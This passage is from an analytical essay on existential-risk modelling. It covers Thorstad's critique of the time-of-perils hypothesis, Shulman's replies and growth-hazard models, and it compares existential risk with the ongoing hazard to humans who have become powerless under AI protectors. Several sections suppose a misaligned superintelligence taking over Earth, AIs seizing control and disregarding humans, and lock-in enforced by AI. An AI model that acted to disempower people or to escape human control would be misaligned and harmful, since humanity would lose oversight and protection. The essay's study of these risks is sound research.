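The dangerous period has to be short, and the risk after it has to be very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has a 64 percent chance of surviving to live a long life, and so has strong reason to be careful, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

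Safety also has to last. If the risk falls to 0.01 percent after two centuries, stays there for 10,000 years and then returns to 20 percent permanently, the 10 percent cut is worth 1.7v instead of 160v. In online discussion, Thorstad has stressed that risk might fall and then rise sharply from time to time, since people will probably invent new weapons.

### Doubts about the fall in risk

Pessimists usually think risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning, risk should rise. He considers several reasons to expect risk to fall and finds each too weak.

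One argument that existential risk will fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Sagan and Ord both hope for this, but say little about how it would happen or how far it would cut the risk. Thorstad takes international unity as a test case. India and China each already contain over 15 percent of the world's population, so joining a single world decision-maker would multiply the number of people each has to care about by less than seven. Thorstad allows for a factor of up to twenty. Even if the risk fell in the same proportion, from 20 percent to 1 percent a century, the table shows that the drop would be far too small.

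Settling other planets would protect humanity against natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up only a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate. A misaligned superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to spare a Martian colony. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, but founding them would take millennia, so they could not bring the time of perils to an early end.

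Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most here. He mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk, but says the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. His conclusion therefore applies to a future in which AI does not bring stability, while most of his critics think it might.

### Shulman's reasons for a risk near zero

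Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, predicted that the rate of catastrophe "approaches zero within a few centuries". He wrote this in reply to the post "The discount rate is not zero", and another reader copied it into the discussion of Thorstad's work.

Most of his reasons concern what a rich civilisation could do. Wealth and technology would protect it from natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological attacks, and countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the winter after it. Local production would make supply chains easy to rebuild, and settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth. The other two reasons rely directly on AI. Aligned AIs would block misaligned ones, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

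Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50 percent likely to reach a state of lasting safety. Anyone who expects a short future has to be over 99 percent confident that civilisation won't reach it, because even a modest chance of lasting safety dominates the average over long periods. He suggested that the remaining risk would be about one in a million per century, mainly from meeting alien civilisations. With two dangerous centuries and a 50 percent chance of reaching that level, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would be worth about 8,000v.

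One reader doubted that aligned AIs could stop misaligned ones so reliably, and thought this danger alone might leave a risk of 1 to 5 percent per century. The reply was that the solar system has room for trillions of AIs per living human, and that once aligned AIs had filled it, a rogue AI would be hopelessly outnumbered and have no spare resources to grow on.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, relies on a weaker assumption. It considers the 0.1 percent annual risk used in the Stern Review on climate change. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which the post argues is implausibly low. Superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces once, or it may turn out to be impossible, in which case that danger never existed. The post assigns a 5 or 10 percent probability to some development that permanently secures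 survival, such as a benign superintelligence with no rivals. At 5 percent, and with Shulman's one in a million, the cut would still be worth about 800v.

Thorstad objects that such probabilities need supporting arguments. Few quantities in nature rise sharply, fall almost to nothing and then stay there forever, so without a specific argument he would give the hypothesis a probability below one in a million. Even at a probability of one in 100,000, Shulman's figure adds only about 0.16v to the value of the cut.

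Others replied that the alternatives are strange too. Humans could not have survived for about 300,000 years at a risk of 20 percent per century, so anyone who thinks the risk is that high now already accepts one sudden jump. It isn't obvious that a risk that has just jumped will stay high forever. Another participant pointed out that it could also rise and fall repeatedly. General expectations about how risks behave don't seem to justify either near-certainty that the risk will fall for good or odds of a million to one against it.

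In a later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that even a one in 100 million chance that humanity survives for a billion years requires a constant risk below about two in a million per century, because risk compounds. That is correct for a single known rate. Someone unsure of the rate can reach a much higher chance of survival by giving 1 percent credence to a risk close enough to zero.

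The critic who objected to a risk that settles at one in 10,000 was referring to Muñoz Morán's model in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, which extends Ord's and Thorstad's models. Whether that long-run risk looks absurd or reasonable depends on the unit. If it is a risk per year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³. If it is a risk per century, which is how Thorstad's table uses the same number, the chance is 37 percent.

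### Whether growing wealth lowers the risk

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more precise account of why risk might fall. They suppose that new technology always makes the world more dangerous, but that a government can trade consumption for safety, for example by banning risky processes or paying for pandemic detection. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and x the fraction of A that it consumes. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is greater than both α and 1.

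For example, let α be 1 and β be 2, and suppose a society consumes everything it can and then becomes ten times as productive. If it still consumes everything, its hazard also rises tenfold. If it consumes only a fifth of what it could, the hazard falls to 40 percent of its old level, and consumption still doubles.

Rich societies have more reason to choose safety, because each increase in consumption adds less to people's welfare than the last, while they would lose everything if they went extinct. If this effect is strong enough, the best policy lets risk rise at first and later reduces it fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. That can happen even if the government cares little about the distant future.

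Thorstad was responding to an earlier version of the model, in which consumption was the source of danger. He objected that the risks people worry about most, such as AI and bioterrorism, come from technology. He added that safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model survives this criticism, and on these points it mostly does. In the newer model, technology itself raises the hazard, and society can reduce the hazard by using less of the technology it has.

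Another of his objections still has force. In the model, risk falls because of good policy, but safety benefits every country, so each would rather let the others pay for it. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero, because stopping growth prolongs the danger. Their argument also depends on society eventually using its wealth or its inventions to become safer.

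In Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model, the hazard is proportional to consumption raised to one power, divided by safety output raised to another. Aschenbrenner warned that a catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminished quickly. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* criticises the model because humanity's survival depends heavily on the two exponents, and there is little evidence about either.

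A small difference in the powers on consumption and safety output can determine whether humanity has any chance of surviving forever. Suppose both quantities grow by 2 percent a year, the power on safety output is 1, and the hazard starts at 0.2 percent a year. If the power on consumption is 0.5, the hazard falls by about 1 percent a year and humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving forever. If the power on consumption is 1.5, the hazard rises by about 1 percent a year and extinction is certain.

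*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario closer to the situation of powerless humans, in which AI has taken over and does nothing to reduce existential risk. The hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth makes it rise at a constant rate. Human extinction is then eventually certain, and faster growth makes it come sooner. If the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.003 percentage points a year, humans last 229 years on average. If growth is ten times faster, they last 72. In another version the hazard levels off at a ceiling, so in the long run it matches the constant risk of premise 3.

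Choosing between such models may matter more than anything people can currently measure. In 2026, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three of them: a time of perils, a Markov chain with competing risks, and a model in which the hazard depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop. He combined evidence on natural extinction rates with forecasts of extinction by 2100 to estimate the chance that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years. According to his abstract, the median estimate ranges from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, almost entirely because of the choice of model. As constant yearly hazards, those figures would be roughly one in 100,000 and one in 1,500. A precise forecast for powerless humans would deserve even less trust, because there is no comparable body of forecasts about them.

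### The two debates premise by premise

The argument about powerless humans and the argument about existential risk have nearly the same structure.

| Premise | Powerless humans | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who controls the risk | Protectors who may not need humans | Humanity, which bears the risk itself |
| 2. Some risk in every period | Protection might end | A catastrophe might happen |
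| 3. The risk has a floor | Protectors never become reliable enough | Risk stays above a fixed level after the time of perils |
| 4. The loss is permanent | Doubtful for losses short of extinction | Obvious for extinction |
| 5. The future is long | Humans need protection for as long as they exist | Most of the possible value lies far ahead |

Both disputes depend on premise 3, and in both the main reason to reject it is that AI could make a political order extremely stable. One example is Shulman's AI police, which would enforce a treaty for billions of years. *AGI and Lock-in*, which he co-wrote, describes this kind of lock-in. If Hanson is right that all institutions decay or change, both kinds of optimist lose their best argument.

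The arguments differ at premise 1. In the growth model, a rich society pays for safety because the decision-makers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. If AIs make the decision, growing wealth gives them the same reason to protect themselves. Wealth would make humans safer only if the AIs already cared about them or needed them for something.

The debates also differ over what counts as a loss. Thorstad uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in which an existential catastrophe either wipes out "Earth-originating intelligent life" too soon or severely and lastingly damages its prospects. AIs built on Earth could count as such life, so if they flourished, humans might die out without an existential catastrophe in this sense. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if everybody survives, so on their view the catastrophe has already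 happened by the time the question of how to protect powerless humans arises.

Most of Shulman's reasons for optimism would apply to powerless humans only if somebody chose to protect them. Advanced technology could stop an epidemic, but its owners would have to use it for people. A space colony protects humans only if it includes some. "Aligned" AIs would protect humans by definition if "aligned" means sharing human goals, but then the argument assumes the goodwill in question. A stable order, like any lock-in, need not include human interests among its fixed aims.

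### Whether existential risk can fall while the hazard to powerless humans stays constant

Someone can, without contradiction, expect existential risk to fall almost to zero and the hazard to powerless humans to stay constant. How easily the two beliefs fit together depends on what the person means by existential risk.

If the term includes disempowerment, there is no conflict. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for instance, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard rate for that event applies only while humans still have control. Even if it fell to zero in every future where they keep control, we could not infer from that how long protection lasts in the futures where they lose it.

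The two views are also compatible if existential risk means the end of all intelligent life from Earth. A civilisation of AIs spread across many star systems could be almost impossible to destroy, while the few humans in its care still depended on the goodwill of each new government.

A constant hazard rate conflicts with the time-of-perils hypothesis if existential risk means human extinction and humans are certain to be powerless. If humans lose protection at a constant rate of 0.1 percent a year, and one loss in six ends in extinction, the yearly risk of human extinction settles at around one in 6,000 and can't approach zero. Someone who thinks humans have only a 30 percent chance of becoming powerless can still expect the estimated risk to fall, because humans tend to die out earlier in the futures where they are powerless, and those futures then drop out of the average.

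Anything that destroys all intelligent life also ends the protection of humans, so if the risk of such an event never falls below some positive level, neither does the hazard to protection. Showing that existential risk has no such minimum doesn't show the same for the hazard to protection, because protection could end while other intelligent life survives.

Still, beliefs can be consistent without being well supported, and how well supported these are depends largely on *why* existential risk is supposed to fall. Someone who expects AIs to enforce a weapons treaty for billions of years should explain why they couldn't enforce a promise to protect humans for as long. A good answer might be that nobody powerful would want to make such a promise. But that supports a forecast of one large risk to humans when the order forms, rather than a small constant hazard. Any humans the order did protect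 would afterwards be nearly as secure as the treaty.

A constant hazard fits better with a civilisation that is hard to destroy but keeps changing politically. Wealth, distance and spare copies could let it survive any number of coups and shifts in values, but any of those changes could bring in rulers with no interest in humans. Anyone who believes that existential risk will fall while the hazard to powerless humans stays constant should probably expect this kind of future rather than a permanent order.

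### One-time and lasting reductions in the hazard

Thorstad's results apply directly to powerless humans if v stands for the value of a century of unbroken protection and r for the hazard per century. With a constant hazard, halving the hazard for this century alone adds half a century of expected protection. Cutting it by a fraction f in *every* century adds f/(1 − f) × v/r. Halving the hazard permanently therefore adds five centuries if it starts at 20 percent and 100 centuries if it starts at 1 percent.

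For a hazard that falls over time, the fair comparison is between reducing the early hazard and reducing the level it later falls to. The table shows the expected number of protected centuries gained by halving the hazard in this century only, and by halving it in every century from the third onwards.

| Hazard per century | Halved this century only | Halved from the third century onwards |
|---|---|---|
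| 20% forever | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1% forever | 0.5 | 98 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 80 | 640 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 800 | 6,400 |

If the hazard will eventually fall, even a one-time cut is extremely valuable, because it gives more people the chance to reach the safe period. The time of perils makes preventing extinction so important for the same reason. Halving the floor is still worth eight times as much in the last two rows if one counts the whole future.

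The order reverses over a shorter horizon. In the third row, if we count only the next thousand years, halving this century's hazard adds about 82 years of expected protection, while halving the later floor adds about one. Someone who mainly cares about the next thirty or forty generations should therefore work on the early danger rather than the floor, which matters more over the next million years.

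A long but temporary improvement is worth less than it seems if the old danger comes back. Thorstad shows that, under a constant hazard, removing all risk for N centuries is worth exactly N centuries. A perfect guarantee for a thousand years would add only a thousand years of expected protection, however long the future might be.

The gain from an improvement also depends on the dangers it leaves in place. If coups and scarcity each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of ending protection, preventing coups raises the average length of protection from 500 years to 1,000. If the hazard from scarcity is only 0.001 percent, preventing coups raises the average from 990 years to 100,000. Thorstad makes this point about biosecurity. One estimate put the cost of a $250 billion programme at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he allows for a total existential risk of 20 percent per century, the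 cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000.

Lasting cuts in risk are harder to find than one-time cuts. Thorstad doubts that anyone alive today can do much about risks thousands of centuries away, since that would require institutions, or their descendants, to last that long. Knowledge is a better candidate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, what researchers learn about safety goes on protecting people from later and stronger AI models, so a month of research lowers all the hazard that follows. A pause in development removes the danger of training new models only while it lasts, and it leaves the danger from models already in use. According to the paper, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

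Powerless humans could not carry out the research needed to lower the hazard rate or make anybody use it, so the reduction would have to come from their protectors or from people who acted before humans lost power. Knowing how to build an AI that reliably cares about humans would lower the floor on the hazard rate only if later generations of AIs chose to build their successors that way.
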